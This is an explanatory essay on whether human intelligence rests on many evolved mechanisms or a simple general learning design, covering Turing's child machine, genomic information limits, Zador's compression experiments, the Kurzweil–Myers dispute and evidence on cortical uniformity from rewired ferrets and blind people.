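# Does human intelligence depend on intricate evolved machinery, or could a small team reproduce it by trial and error?

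## The two views and the terms of the dispute

Human-level artificial intelligence usually means a computer system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, including work that is new to it. The human brain is the only undisputed example of such intelligence, and natural selection produced it over hundreds of millions of years. People who forecast when a machine might match it, and how abruptly, therefore often start by asking how much evolution had to build into the brain before learning could supply the rest.

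On the evolved-machinery view, human intelligence rests on many finely tuned mechanisms, which AI builders would have to reproduce one by one. On the simple-learner view, it rests on a fairly simple general learning design, run at large scale, which researchers can find by experiment. The first view suggests slow progress made by many people, while the second leaves open that a small group could make much of the progress quickly. Neither conclusion follows automatically, because a simple design can still be hard to find, and a machine may not need the brain's design at all.

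### What each side claims

The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby likened the mind to a "crowded zoo of evolved, domain-specific programs", with separate ones for tasks such as recognising faces, choosing mates and watching for predators. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky similarly traced intelligence to a great diversity of parts. Cannell (2015) quotes Cosmides and Tooby's line in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* to dispute it.

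This view allows for plenty of learning, and its strongest form is a claim about what makes learning possible. John McCarthy, another founder of AI research, gave the example that objects continue to exist when nobody looks at them and usually move along continuous paths. In *The Well-Designed Child*, McCarthy (1997) thought it very likely that evolution designed children to interpret what they sense in terms of such objects, so that a child never has to discover the idea of a persistent object from raw sensation. In 2007 slides with the same title, he contrasted this child with the "Lockean" baby, the blank slate that AI researchers had been proposing to build since 1950.

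Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) make a more recent argument about timing in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*. They point out that no animal starts life with a randomly connected nervous system. Development also works as a kind of curriculum, because infants begin with blurred sight and muscles that move in linked groups, which reduces what they have to handle, and both restrictions ease as they grow. If that schedule matters, evolution shaped the order in which infants learn things as well as the nervous system they start with.

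Even in its strongest form, the simple-learner view includes some innate structure. Cannell grants that the genome supplies the learning and reward machinery, which he calls somewhat complicated, along with a rough initial architecture and a small library of simple circuits. He argues that everything else of significance in adult thinking is learned. He also argues that selection should favour a compact learner, because extra genetic code carries a penalty and short solutions are exponentially easier to find than long ones. He admits that these considerations are hard to quantify.

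Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, goes further and describes the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random connections. He expects AI researchers to eventually find its "simple(ish) core of intelligence". His main evidence is the breadth of what people do. People invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design, and none of these has an obvious connection to survival on the African savannah. Anyone who thinks the brain is a collection of special-purpose mechanisms has to explain that breadth, though they could answer that a few of the mechanisms are themselves quite general.

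These positions are the ends of a range. Cannell says they differ mainly in how much task-specific information they attribute to the genome and how much to experience. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes a similar spectrum in terms of "special sauce", asking how much of what evolution added to people a machine would need. Michael Nielsen falls somewhere between the two views in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. He doubts that anyone will ever write an intelligent program in a thousand lines of code, but he thinks people can grasp the principles behind the brain's design. He ends with a remark by the mathematician Jack Schwartz that some of the developments under debate might be "one hundred Nobel prizes away".

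### The parts of a learning system

A small neural network that learns to read handwritten digits helps show what the two sides disagree about. A neural network is a program made of simple units joined by weighted connections. This one has 784 input units, one for each pixel in a 28-by-28 image. These feed a middle layer of 30 units, which feed 10 output units, one for each digit. Each unit after the input layer multiplies every incoming signal by the weight of its connection, sums the results, adds a constant of its own and outputs a number that depends on the total. The network's answer is the digit whose output unit produces the highest number.

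The architecture is the fixed arrangement of layers in sequence, with every unit connected to every unit in the next layer. The hyperparameters are the settings the programmer chooses before learning starts, such as the number of units in the middle layer (30 here) and the learning rate, which controls how much each weight changes at each step.

The learning rule is the procedure that changes the weights. For each training picture the program measures the error E, the gap between its ten outputs and the right answer. It then works out how a slight change in each weight w would alter that error, and adjusts the weight accordingly:

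w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

Here η is the learning rate. The procedure is called gradient descent, and backpropagation is the usual way to compute all the slopes ∂E/∂w in a single backward pass through the network.

The learned content is the values of the weights and constants after training. There are 784 × 30 + 30 × 10 = 23,820 weights and 40 constants, so 23,860 numbers in all. They start out random, so the network's first answers are no better than chance. No programmer wrote any of the trained values, which contain all the network's information about digits.

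An innate prior is knowledge or bias present before experience. This network has very little. A programmer could add some by making each middle unit look at one small patch of the picture and apply the same weights to every patch, which builds in the assumption that a stroke is the same wherever it appears. The programmer could also copy in starting weights from a network that already reads letters. The prior is in the architecture in the first case and in the initial weights in the second, so it is not a separate component. Cannell concedes that a theorist can always smuggle innate abilities into a supposedly general learner in this way, though he expects the prior to be extremely small in bits compared with the learned model.

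Applied to the brain, the terms divide the two views roughly as follows.

| Part | Evolved-machinery view | Simple-learner view |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Many regions and circuits, each with its own intricate plan | A rough overall plan, with similar modules repeated many times |
| Hyperparameters | Numerous, and tuned by region and by age | Well chosen, but few enough to find by experiment |
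| Learning rule | Several, adapted to different tasks | One general rule, or a handful |
| Innate prior | Rich: objects, faces, elements of grammar | Thin: rewards and some simple circuits |
| Learned content | Fills in what innate structure leaves open | Nearly all adult skill and knowledge |

The two sides disagree most about the innate prior. They disagree less about hyperparameters than it seems, since a simple design with badly chosen settings may not learn at all, and evolution had a long time to choose good ones. The economist Robin Hanson instead emphasizes accumulated content, and in *Debating Yudkowsky* he doubts that better architecture yields huge gains.

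### Turing's child machine

Turing (1950) gave an early and unusually concrete statement of the simple-learner view in the paper that introduced the imitation game, a test in which a machine must pass for a person in written conversation. He first considered writing the program for an adult mind by hand. He said he would be surprised if satisfactory play needed more than 10⁹ binary digits of storage, at least against a blind opponent. He could produce about a thousand digits of program a day, so about sixty workers might finish in fifty years if they had to discard none of their work. At that rate, working every day of the year, they would produce about 1.1 billion digits. Turing wrote that a quicker method seemed desirable.

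His quicker method was to write a program for a child's mind and then educate it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." He hoped the mechanism would be slight enough to program easily, and he assumed the education would take about as much work as a human child's. He gave no estimate for writing the child program. His estimate of sixty workers and fifty years was for the slower method he wanted to avoid.

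Turing did not expect the first child machine to be a good one. An experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He gave two reasons to hope that this search would be faster than evolution. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an intelligent experimenter can measure it sooner. The experimenter is also not limited to random mutations, because once he has traced the cause of a weakness, he can probably think of a change that will fix it.

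Both reasons are plausible, but the second fits poorly with Turing's remark a few pages later that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it. An experimenter who cannot see why a machine fails will find it harder to choose the right change, and may have to rely on something closer to blind variation. The first reason is limited too, because the experimenter must educate a machine at least far enough to see how it is turning out before judging its design.

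Turing knew that the evidence for the notebook comparison was thin, and said he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views. He had taught one child machine a few things, but his method was too unorthodox for him to count the experiment as a real success. He also left open how much to build into the machine, writing that one might make it as simple as possible or give it a complete system of logical inference. His paper therefore already contains both ends of the present range. In *Child machines*, Proudfoot (2017) traces the ambition to build such a machine into social robotics, where researchers want robots that can point, smile and recognise a carer's face as infants do.

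Dupoux and colleagues propose a modern version of this two-level search. A set of parameters φ, representing the information in the genome, fixes the learner's architecture and starting state. In an inner loop, equivalent to one lifetime, the learner changes through experience while φ stays the same. An outer loop, equivalent to evolution, then scores the whole lifetime and adjusts φ. Each lifetime gives the outer loop only one data point, so the researchers expect the search to need millions of simulated lifetimes, each with millions of learning steps. In these terms, the two views differ over how much of φ has to be right before the inner loop produces anything like human intelligence.

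### Length, search and necessity

People arguing about evolution and AI tend to conflate three separate questions. The first is description length, or how many bits it takes to write a design down. The second is search effort, or how many trials and how much computation and labour it takes to find the design. The third is necessity, or whether AI needs that design at all.

A short design can be very hard to find. Byrnes gives the example of mathematical proofs, many of which look elegant in hindsight but took a great deal of work to discover. The Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, has long carried a million-dollar prize, and no one can tell from the difficulty of proving it whether a proof would be short or long. Cannell is right that shorter designs are exponentially easier to find by chance. But there are 2ⁿ different strings of n bits, so a design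 of only 1,000 bits, about as much as 125 typed characters, is one of about 10³⁰¹ strings of that length, which is far too many to search blindly.

The digit network's 23,860 weights, by contrast, take up more than 760,000 bits when stored at 32 bits each, yet an ordinary laptop can find a good set within minutes. The search is quick because each small improvement reduces the error a little, so every training picture gives some indication of how to adjust every weight. Many different sets of weights also work about equally well. Turing expected the same of learning in general, supposing that very many behaviours would probably satisfy the teacher. The ease of a search therefore depends much more on useful feedback from near misses and a large number of acceptable answers than on the length of the answer.

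Someone can accept the simple-learner view of the brain and still expect a long wait. Byrnes notes that researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars without finding the algorithm he believes the cortex runs. His low estimate, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research, covers only the work between the new approach's first impressive results and superintelligence. Someone else may think the design is intricate but the search for it is easy to automate. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, recommends putting far more research into automating that search, so that a simple algorithm produces general intelligence, as Darwinian evolution did, instead of engineers assembling it by hand.

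Kokotajlo uses flight to address whether the brain's complexity is necessary for intelligence. Birds flap, soar for long distances and use energy sparingly, and engineers built aeroplanes without matching them in any of this. Data collected by his assistant show that powered flight arrived at about the time engines reached the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. He argues that the human brain would look exactly as it does now even if a very simple network ten times its size, trained for ten times as long, could do everything it does. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and make birth harder, and a longer childhood would expose the young to more danger, so selection would still have favoured efficient designs and inborn instincts. Some of the complexity may have nothing to do with ability and serve only to keep a capable animal interested in reproducing.

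Kokotajlo concludes that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence about how hard AI will be to build. Anyone who cites a feature of the brain as a reason to expect AI late has to argue both that AI needs the feature and that researchers will not find it soon after they have enough computing power. This requirement seems right. The flight example is less convincing because it is only one case, and a fairly favourable one, since staying in the air is a single goal that anyone can check. Kokotajlo himself calls it weak evidence and asks for a study of other inventions that had a counterpart in nature.

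### Which observations would favour each view

The strongest evidence for the simple-learner view would be a system with a short design and random starting weights that became able to learn new skills across many fields as quickly as people do, mainly because its builders made it larger and gave it more experience. Evidence that one region of the cortex can take over the work of another would also support this view. The evolved-machinery view would gain support if general learners could not acquire the abilities that infants show before relevant experience, even when given a comparable amount of experience, or if machines reached human performance only after engineers had added many separately designed parts.

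Another test is whether the brain learns by backpropagation. *Brains and backprop* (2018) argues that if it does, evolution and engineers have converged on the same solution, and AI is probably not missing any secret ingredient. If evolution could plausibly have produced backpropagation but the brain uses something else, AI probably still lacks an important algorithm. If evolution could not have produced it, its absence from the brain is weak evidence for either view. One reader objected in the comments that the learning rule might matter less than what it works on, since a child could learn by backpropagation and still depend on inborn knowledge of grammar.

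Some familiar observations do little to show which view is right. Systematic errors in human reasoning could come from faults in innate programs, or from a lack of skills that people never had the time or motivation to learn, as Cannell points out. People's inability to learn a task in practice is also weak evidence for innate machinery, because a general learner can run out of time, memory or useful experience too.

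## How much of the brain the genome can specify

Children inherit nearly all of what evolution built into the human brain through their DNA, so the length of the genome limits how large this innate prior can be. Both sides of the dispute cite that limit. People who favour the simple-learner view stress that the genome holds far less information than an adult brain. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador also accepts this, but in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019) he argues that animals are born with a great deal of innate structure, which evolution had to compress to fit in the genome.

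### Counting the bits

DNA is a chain built from four kinds of chemical letters, so each position, or base pair, can hold at most 2 bits. The human genome has nearly 3.1 billion base pairs, according to *The regulatory landscape of interacting RNA and protein pools in cellular homeostasis*. The genome can therefore hold at most about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes.

A complete wiring list for the brain would be far longer. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Why AI needs a genome* gives the brain about 86 billion neurons, each in contact with about a thousand others, and Zador's round figure for the connections, or synapses, is 100 trillion. Each entry in the list has to pick out one target from 86 billion neurons, which takes log₂(8.6 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 36 bits. So:

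10¹⁴ synapses × 36 bits = 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits

3.6 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (6.2 × 10⁹) ≈ 580,000

The list would be some 600,000 times longer than the genome, and it would not include the strength of any connection. Even if each neuron could reach only its 10,000 nearest neighbours, which would cut an entry to about 13 bits, the list would still be more than 200,000 times longer than the genome.

The genome's usable information is less than 775 megabytes, because most of the genome probably does nothing that matters to the organism. Geneticists estimate the functional share by looking for constrained DNA, which changes unusually little over evolution because harmful mutations in it die out. *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting, 2023) reports a comparison of 240 mammals that found constraint on at least 332 million base pairs, 11.6% of those compared. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*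 (Rands, Meader and colleagues, 2014) gave an earlier estimate of about 253 million. *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans* (Di, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead uses genetic variation among living people, and infers that mutations do harm in about 7–9% of the noncoding genome, the part that does not code for proteins.

The ENCODE project produced a much larger estimate. It mapped biochemical activity across the genome and classed 80.4% of the genome as functional, according to *Inferring Selective Constraint from Population Genomic Data Suggests Recent Regulatory Turnover*. But biochemical activity is a weak test of function. Ponting notes that 88% of 15.6 million sites where regulatory proteins attach to DNA show no sign that evolution has preserved them.

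Nobody knows how much of the functional DNA concerns the brain, and there may be no precise answer, since neurons use many of the same genes as other cells. In Neural Networks and Deep Learning, Nielsen assumes for the sake of argument that half of the genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees concerns the brain. Applying the same fraction to the functional DNA gives about 40 megabytes.

| Part of the genome counted | Bits | Megabytes | Wiring list is longer by a factor of |
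|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 6.2 billion | 775 | 580,000 |
| Biochemically active (80.4%) | 5.0 billion | 623 | 720,000 |
| Constrained, 2023 estimate | 664 million | 83 | 5.4 million |
| Constrained, 2014 estimate | 506 million | 63 | 7.1 million |
| Half of the 2023 estimate | 332 million | 42 | 11 million |

### Rules in place of a wiring list

On any of these figures, the genome cannot list the brain's connections, so it has to hold rules that produce them as the brain grows. In Zador's simplest example, every neuron in a grid connects to its four nearest neighbours, and this rule stays the same length however large the grid becomes. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) points out that evolution can also copy a working module and put the copy to a new use. Experience supplies much of the remaining detail, and chance supplies some where many different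 wirings would work equally well. *The Genomic Code* (2024) compares the genome to a generative model, a program that produces varied examples of one type, and treats randomness in development as part of how it works.

The genome could still specify many rules. Nielsen puts English text at about 1 bit per letter, and at that rate 332 million bits is 66 million words, or some 80 copies of the King James Bible. Those bits, about forty megabytes, could instead hold four thousand mechanisms of ten kilobytes each, which should be enough for the evolved programs that Cosmides and Tooby describe. This limit rules out an innate prior as detailed as the adult brain but leaves room for a very rich one. It also doesn't show how hard the rules are to find, because even a short design can take a long search.

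The size of an animal's genome is only loosely related to the size of its brain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, wired in largely the same way in every member of an inbred strain, but its genome has about 100 million base pairs, which can hold 200 million bits. A table with one bit for each possible connection would need 302² ≈ 91,000 bits, less than a two-thousandth of that capacity. Zador therefore thinks the worm's genome, unlike a human's, can act as a lookup table for these connections.

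Humans have about 285 million times as many neurons as the worm but only about 31 times as many base pairs. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) gives roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes for humans, and the worm has about as many. These figures fit the idea that large brains come mostly from repeating parts that small genomes can already describe. The gene counts are limited evidence for this, however, because they leave out the DNA that controls when and where each gene is active, which can differ greatly between species with the same number of genes. Protein-coding sequence makes up only about 1% of the human genome, and more than nine-tenths of the constrained DNA lies outside it.

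### Zador's case for innate structure

Zador points out that a colt walks within hours of birth and that spiders are born ready to hunt. Engineers used more than ten million labelled examples to train one system that answers questions about pictures. A child would have to ask a question every second for months to get as many. Zador concludes that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from a clever learning algorithm that engineers have yet to discover.

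Zador's best evidence comes from deer mice. Closely related species dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and young mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the same kind of burrow as their biological parents. Zador also explains why selection would favour inborn skill. Suppose two species end up equally capable, but one performs at 98% of its adult level at birth while the other starts at 50% and needs a month of learning to catch up. More of the first species survive to breed, and they breed sooner. Selection favours learning only when it leads to a higher final level, for example because each animal has to find out where fruit grows in its own surroundings.

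Innate abilities have to be encoded in the genome, which is too small to specify the brain's wiring in detail. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and suggests that it favours general rules that carry over to new situations, much as a simple curve often predicts new data better than a complicated one. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of the human one, so evolution could have produced a longer human genome. Zador takes this as a hint that the limit may be useful.

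The evidence that animals have much innate structure comes from the colts and deer mice. The bottleneck only restricts the form that structure can take. The case for innate structure is weaker for people than for most animals because, as Zador says, humans spend more time learning than perhaps any other species. He also gives the simple-learner view some support. He notes that visual and auditory cortex have similar wiring, and he thinks human intelligence may be only a small step beyond that of a mouse. But he rejects the idea that a blank general-purpose learner could match an animal that starts with the right innate structure.

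### Compressing a network into a small genome

Zador and three co-workers later tested whether a short set of rules could produce a network that works without any training (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*). They used two networks. The larger, the p-network (for phenotype), performs a task such as recognising digits. The much smaller g-network (for genome) takes the labels of two neurons in the p-network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of neurons fills in the p-network's weights.

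The researchers began with a p-network with random weights and trained it briefly on the task. They then trained the g-network to reproduce the resulting weights, put the g-network's approximate weights back into the p-network, and repeated the cycle 500 times. They tested the generated p-network on new images before any further training. A network with random weights gets 10% right on both image tasks, because each has ten categories.

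| Task | Weights and constants in the p-network | Compression | Correct before training | Correct after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs | 1,369,738 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

On the video game BeamRider, the generated network played almost as well in its first game as a fully trained one, even at about 3,500-fold compression. On a task that involved making a simulated cheetah run, compression was only 4.9-fold. The generated network made the cheetah run in a conventional way from the first attempt, while networks trained from random weights often made it tumble or slide on its back.

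These results show that a small set of numbers can encode a working skill. They are weaker evidence about the ability to learn, which matters more for human intelligence. To the researchers' surprise, the compressed photograph networks learned no faster than random ones. The compressed networks started at a higher level and then followed the same learning curve.

Results on new tasks were mixed. A g-network trained on digits slightly slowed learning on images of clothing. One trained on photographs sped up learning on images of house numbers as much as copying the whole trained network did, with 92 times fewer parameters. When the researchers transferred only the earliest layers, the compressed version did better than direct copying, perhaps because those layers pick out features that many kinds of image share.

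The experiments also fall well short of the compression a brain needs, which is at least several hundred thousand-fold. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that their method could scale, because the smallest possible g-network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. They did not show that a g-network that small would preserve useful skills in a brain-sized network.

Their search was also much easier than evolution's. Each cycle fed trained weights back into the artificial genome, as if parents could pass on what they had learned, which the researchers acknowledge is biologically unrealistic. How quickly they found good rules is therefore weak evidence of how long evolution needed, or how long engineers would need without a trained network to copy.

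### Kurzweil, Myers and the missing decoder

The futurist Ray Kurzweil used the amount of information in the genome to estimate how long a program for the brain would be. In an earlier estimate, in Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, he put the useful information in the genome at 23 million bytes. In 2010, he started from 800 million bytes, compressed them to 50 million, and assigned half of those to the brain. He equated the resulting 25 million bytes with a million lines of code. The neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate the brain, according to Gizmodo's *Reverse engineering of human brain likely by 2020*.

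The biologist P. Z. Myers objected that the genome contains no design for the brain, only molecular tools and the logic that switches them on and off, and that the brain takes shape as cells interact. Kurzweil answered that he was claiming only that the genome limits how much information the brain can contain before it interacts with its environment. He had never proposed to work out the brain from its DNA. In a second reply, *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010), Myers said that the size of a seed cannot limit the complexity of a process that keeps adding information. He compared Kurzweil's reasoning to counting the transistors in an Intel chip and concluding that this measures the software that runs on it.

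The length of a description depends on what reads it. A machine with a complete brain design already stored inside it could print the design on receiving a single bit. To compare descriptions fairly, the length of the reader, or decoder, has to count as well. If K_D(x) is the length of the shortest input that makes decoder D produce x, and L(D) is the length of a program that makes an ordinary computer behave like D, then:

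K_computer(x) ≤ K_D(x) + L(D)

Here x is the design of a newborn's brain, the input is the genome, and D is the egg cell and womb together with the chemistry they depend on. Kurzweil counted the genome but left out L(D), so Myers is right that the genome alone sets no limit on the length of a computer program for the brain. How much this matters depends on how large L(D) is.

Much of the egg's machinery adds little information beyond the genome, because the mother's cells built it from her own DNA, and a human genome already includes the instructions. An estimate that relies on this point should also include the half of the functional genome that supposedly has nothing to do with the brain, since that half helps build the machinery that reads the genome. The full 83 megabytes is therefore the safer starting figure.

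Chemistry is a bigger problem. The basic laws may be short to write down, but simulating how a growing embryo's proteins fold and interact would take far more computation than anyone has. A programmer would have to replace the chemistry with simpler mechanisms, and nobody knows how long that code would be.

Myers was thinking partly of sensory experience. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), a blog post closer to his side, explains in more detail that visual cortex needs visual stimulation to develop and the language areas need exposure to language. Experience does add information to the brain, but a learning machine can receive it too, and this learned content does not lengthen the starting program. Myers's chip analogy has the same weakness, because much of a person's "software" comes from upbringing and education.

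The experiments by Shuvaev and colleagues have a small version of the decoder problem. Their 322-fold compression figure for digits counts the 1,973 numbers in the g-networks but leaves out the neuron labels and the code that turns the g-networks' outputs into a working network. The labels for the input neurons also give each pixel's position in the image, so the decoder supplies some knowledge of the layout that the figure doesn't count.

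Kurzweil's limit holds in a weaker form, as tens of megabytes plus a decoder that nobody has measured. The egg and the womb have no obvious place for gigabytes of further instructions specific to the brain. But the limit does not support his forecast that researchers would understand the brain's basic principles within two decades. Myers complained that Kurzweil gave no measure of how much researchers already understood or how fast they were learning, and neither can be inferred from the size of the genome.

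## Whether the cortex is one general learner or many specialised parts

The functional part of the genome could encode either thousands of separate mechanisms or one learning design that development repeats across a large sheet of tissue. The debate over which one evolution produced is mostly about the cortex, because human vision, language and planning all depend on it.

### The modular and uniform accounts

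Minsky gave the modular account its best-known form in AI. In his "Society of Mind" theory, which he developed in the 1970s and 1980s, a mind consists of many simple but very different processes, which he called agents. He wrote that "the trick" that makes people intelligent "is that there is no trick." He later told reviewers of his book that the brain has hundreds of regions and cell clusters with significantly different architecture, and that many of them take part in demonstrably different mental activities. Nielsen, who quotes both passages in Neural Networks and Deep Learning, accepts that the regions differ but argues that they might still follow common principles. He compares them to comets and planets, which move very differently under one law of gravity, though this comparison shows only that common principles could exist.

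Cosmides and Tooby expected diversity because natural selection has no particular tendency to produce designs that run on simple, general principles. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, built a theory of AI on this idea. He described human intelligence as a "supersystem" of parts that depend on one another, like the organs of a body. A person needs a heart to catch prey, for example, even though the heart is not an organ for catching prey. He accused AI researchers of "physics envy" for looking for a single principle behind intelligence and ignoring the rest of the mind.

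Yudkowsky claimed that the mind's parts do internal jobs and that general intelligence fails without them. In the "crowded zoo", by contrast, a mind could lose one program and keep the others. He also allowed that a part that looks like a narrow adaptation may do general work. His example is face recognition, where evidence from brain damage suggests that the same tissue helps people acquire other kinds of very fine visual expertise.

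He also explained why complicated machinery would be the same in everyone. Suppose an eye needs five parts, each from its own gene, and each gene occurs independently in 20% of the population. Only 1 in 3,125 people (0.2⁵) would have a complete eye. Selection can therefore build a complicated organ only out of genes that nearly everyone has. This seems right, but a simple learning system would also spread to everyone if it was useful enough, so a shared brain plan fits both accounts.

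The view that the cortex is uniform goes back to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who found much the same structure throughout it and proposed that all of it runs a common algorithm. Cannell builds on this, describing general-purpose modules that are repeated across the cortex as it develops. The human primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, contains some 200 million neurons, but Cannell sees no reason to think its starting design is more complex than that of a much smaller module.

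*“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (Byrnes, revised 2026) says that a part of the brain learns from scratch if its first signals are no more useful to the animal than random ones, and become useful only as it learns. Byrnes thinks this is true of more than 90% of the human brain by volume. The cortex and the striatum, a structure beneath it, make up about 80%, and the cerebellum, at the back of the head, adds about 10%. His figure was 96% until 2024, when he decided that two deeper structures, the thalamus and the pallidum, did not clearly learn from scratch. These figures measure only volume, so most of the evolved information could still be in the remaining tenth, which on his account carries the instincts.

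The claim that the cortex learns from scratch doesn't imply that it uses a single algorithm. Byrnes says that a cortex with 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms in 50,000 places would still count as learning from scratch, as long as each began with nothing useful learned. He separately holds that the 180 or so distinguishable areas of the human cortex run roughly the same algorithm, with different hyperparameters, connections and training signals. He points out that the cortex has three layers in some places and six in others, with fairly continuous gradations between them, and argues that two unrelated algorithms would not blend into each other like this, with a working algorithm at every step. The argument is reasonable, but a gradual change in the layers may not mean a gradual change in what they compute.

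One reader with a background in neuroscience objected that cortical areas also differ in how they develop, and suggested that only Jeff Hawkins, who popularised the idea of a single cortical algorithm, believes in literal uniformity. Byrnes replied by quoting Hawkins, who says that Mountcastle knew there were variations and that the issue is how much all regions have in common. On that reading, the two accounts differ in degree.

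### Ferrets with visual input to auditory cortex

The best-known evidence for a common algorithm comes from ferrets. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) operated on ferrets one day after birth. They cut off the normal input to the auditory thalamus, which relays signals about sound to the cortex, and destroyed a midbrain structure where many fibres from the eyes usually end. Fibres from the eyes grew into the auditory thalamus instead. The surgery left the cortex and its usual connections from the thalamus intact, so the auditory cortex developed while receiving signals from the eyes.

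Many neurons in normal visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular tilt. Neurons that prefer the same tilt sit together, and the preferred tilt rotates around certain points, called pinwheel centres. When the rewired ferrets were adults, the researchers showed them striped patterns, recorded which patches of auditory cortex became active, and found the same kind of map. Single neurons were as sharply tuned to tilt as those in normal visual cortex, but the patches were larger and less regular. The same procedure produced no visual signal in the auditory cortex of two normal ferrets.

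The connections within the cortex had changed too. The researchers injected a tracer at one spot and counted the patches of cells that sent fibres to it.

| | Normal auditory cortex | Rewired auditory cortex | Normal visual cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinwheel centres per mm² | No visual map | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| Patches of cells connected to one spot | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Direction in which those cells spread furthest | Front to back | Side to side | Side to side |

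Normal auditory cortex represents pitch along one dimension. In an earlier experiment by the same group, *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*, Roe, Pallas and colleagues found that rewired auditory cortex contained a two-dimensional map of the retina, the light-sensitive sheet at the back of the eye. Their 1992 paper, *Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets*, found clear deficits in single cells. Compared with cells in normal visual cortex, rewired cells responded to larger parts of the visual field, responded more weakly to visual stimuli and took longer to respond when the researchers stimulated their inputs electrically. Sharma and colleagues later measured similar firing rates in the two kinds of cortex, so the weaker response may depend on the test.

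To find out whether the animals could use this input, Sur's group rewired one side of the brain and trained ferrets to respond in one way to lights and in another to sounds. When the researchers then showed lights in the part of the visual field that only the rewired pathway covered, the ferrets gave the response they had learned for lights. They could also tell fine stripes from coarse ones, though with lower acuity than normal. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) describes how the ferrets still performed well after the researchers destroyed the usual visual relay. When the researchers then destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the animals mostly stopped detecting the lights but still detected sounds.

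It is unclear how much of the deficit was due to the auditory cortex. Most of its visual input came from a class of retinal cells called W cells, while normal visual cortex mainly receives signals from two other classes. *Cross-Modal Plasticity Results in Increased Inhibition in Primary Auditory Cortical Areas* lists sparse visual input among the reasons responses to light are hard to evoke in these animals. If poor input caused the poor vision, the deficit would be weak evidence about what the tissue could learn. According to Bioprocess Online (2000), Sur told Reuters that other areas could take over from a lost visual cortex "in principle, but not in practice".

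The disorder of the map may also matter less than it seems. Mice that lack the protein reelin grow a disorganised visual cortex, but *The disorganized visual cortex in reelin-deficient mice is functional* reports that their visual acuity was 0.40 cycles per degree, compared with 0.38 in normal littermates. However, the test measured a reflex that makes mice follow moving stripes, and that reflex may not need the cortex.

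Makin and Krakauer dispute the usual interpretation of the ferrets. They say an area has truly reorganised only if it receives a new input, performs a computation it could not perform before, and contributes to behaviour by doing so. In the light-and-sound test, a ferret only had to notice a light, which doesn't require neurons tuned to tilt. Auditory and visual cortex also have similar basic wiring, and Sur's group had suggested that the primary sensory areas perform similar stereotyped operations whatever the sense. Makin and Krakauer add that nobody knows whether prefrontal cortex, which lacks that wiring, would respond to input from the eyes in the same way.

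This criticism weakens the uniform account less than its title suggests. If auditory cortex can process images because it already does much the same thing to sounds, then at least two areas share a mechanism, as Mountcastle proposed. The objection about prefrontal cortex is more serious, because the ferret experiments show a shared mechanism only in primary sensory areas. Extending the claim to language and planning requires other evidence.

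The experiments also don't show that the shared mechanism is simple, because evolution could have produced an intricate circuit once and then copied it across the cortex. They don't identify the learning rule either. Cannell reports that many learning algorithms produce features like those of the cortex when trained on suitable sensory data, and he calls this a computational proof of the hypothesis that the cortex uses one learning algorithm. The result seems to count against that hypothesis, because if many algorithms produce tilt-sensitive units from images, two areas could do so with different algorithms.

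### Visual cortex in people born blind

A similar experiment happens without surgery when someone is born blind. Brain scans show activity in the visual cortex of blind people while they read Braille, listen to complex sounds or do language tasks. Cannell also cites blind people who find their way by making clicks and listening to the echoes, which they process largely in cortex that sighted people use for vision. If the visual cortex were built only for seeing, it should not be useful for these tasks.

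Activity alone doesn't prove that the region is doing useful work, so researchers tried disrupting it. In one experiment that Makin and Krakauer review, magnetic pulses at the back of the head doubled blind people's errors in reading Braille, compared with sham stimulation. Makin and Krakauer are suspicious because the pulses did more harm there than over the area that handles touch and movement of the reading hand, which should matter more for reading Braille. In another experiment, such pulses disrupted blind people's processing of word meanings, so the Braille errors may have had little to do with touch. The effects of repeated pulses also spread beyond the target.

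They add that most of the non-visual activity is in higher visual areas, some of which also respond to touch in sighted people. A region that works out motion, say, might use input from the eyes or the fingers. Vision dominates in a sighted person, while in a blind person the weaker input from touch becomes stronger because nothing competes with it. This view is more modular than Cannell's, since the region does the same job whatever the input. But Cannell could reply that the region has that job only because of where its connections lead. The scans cannot settle this, because both explanations predict activity in the same places.

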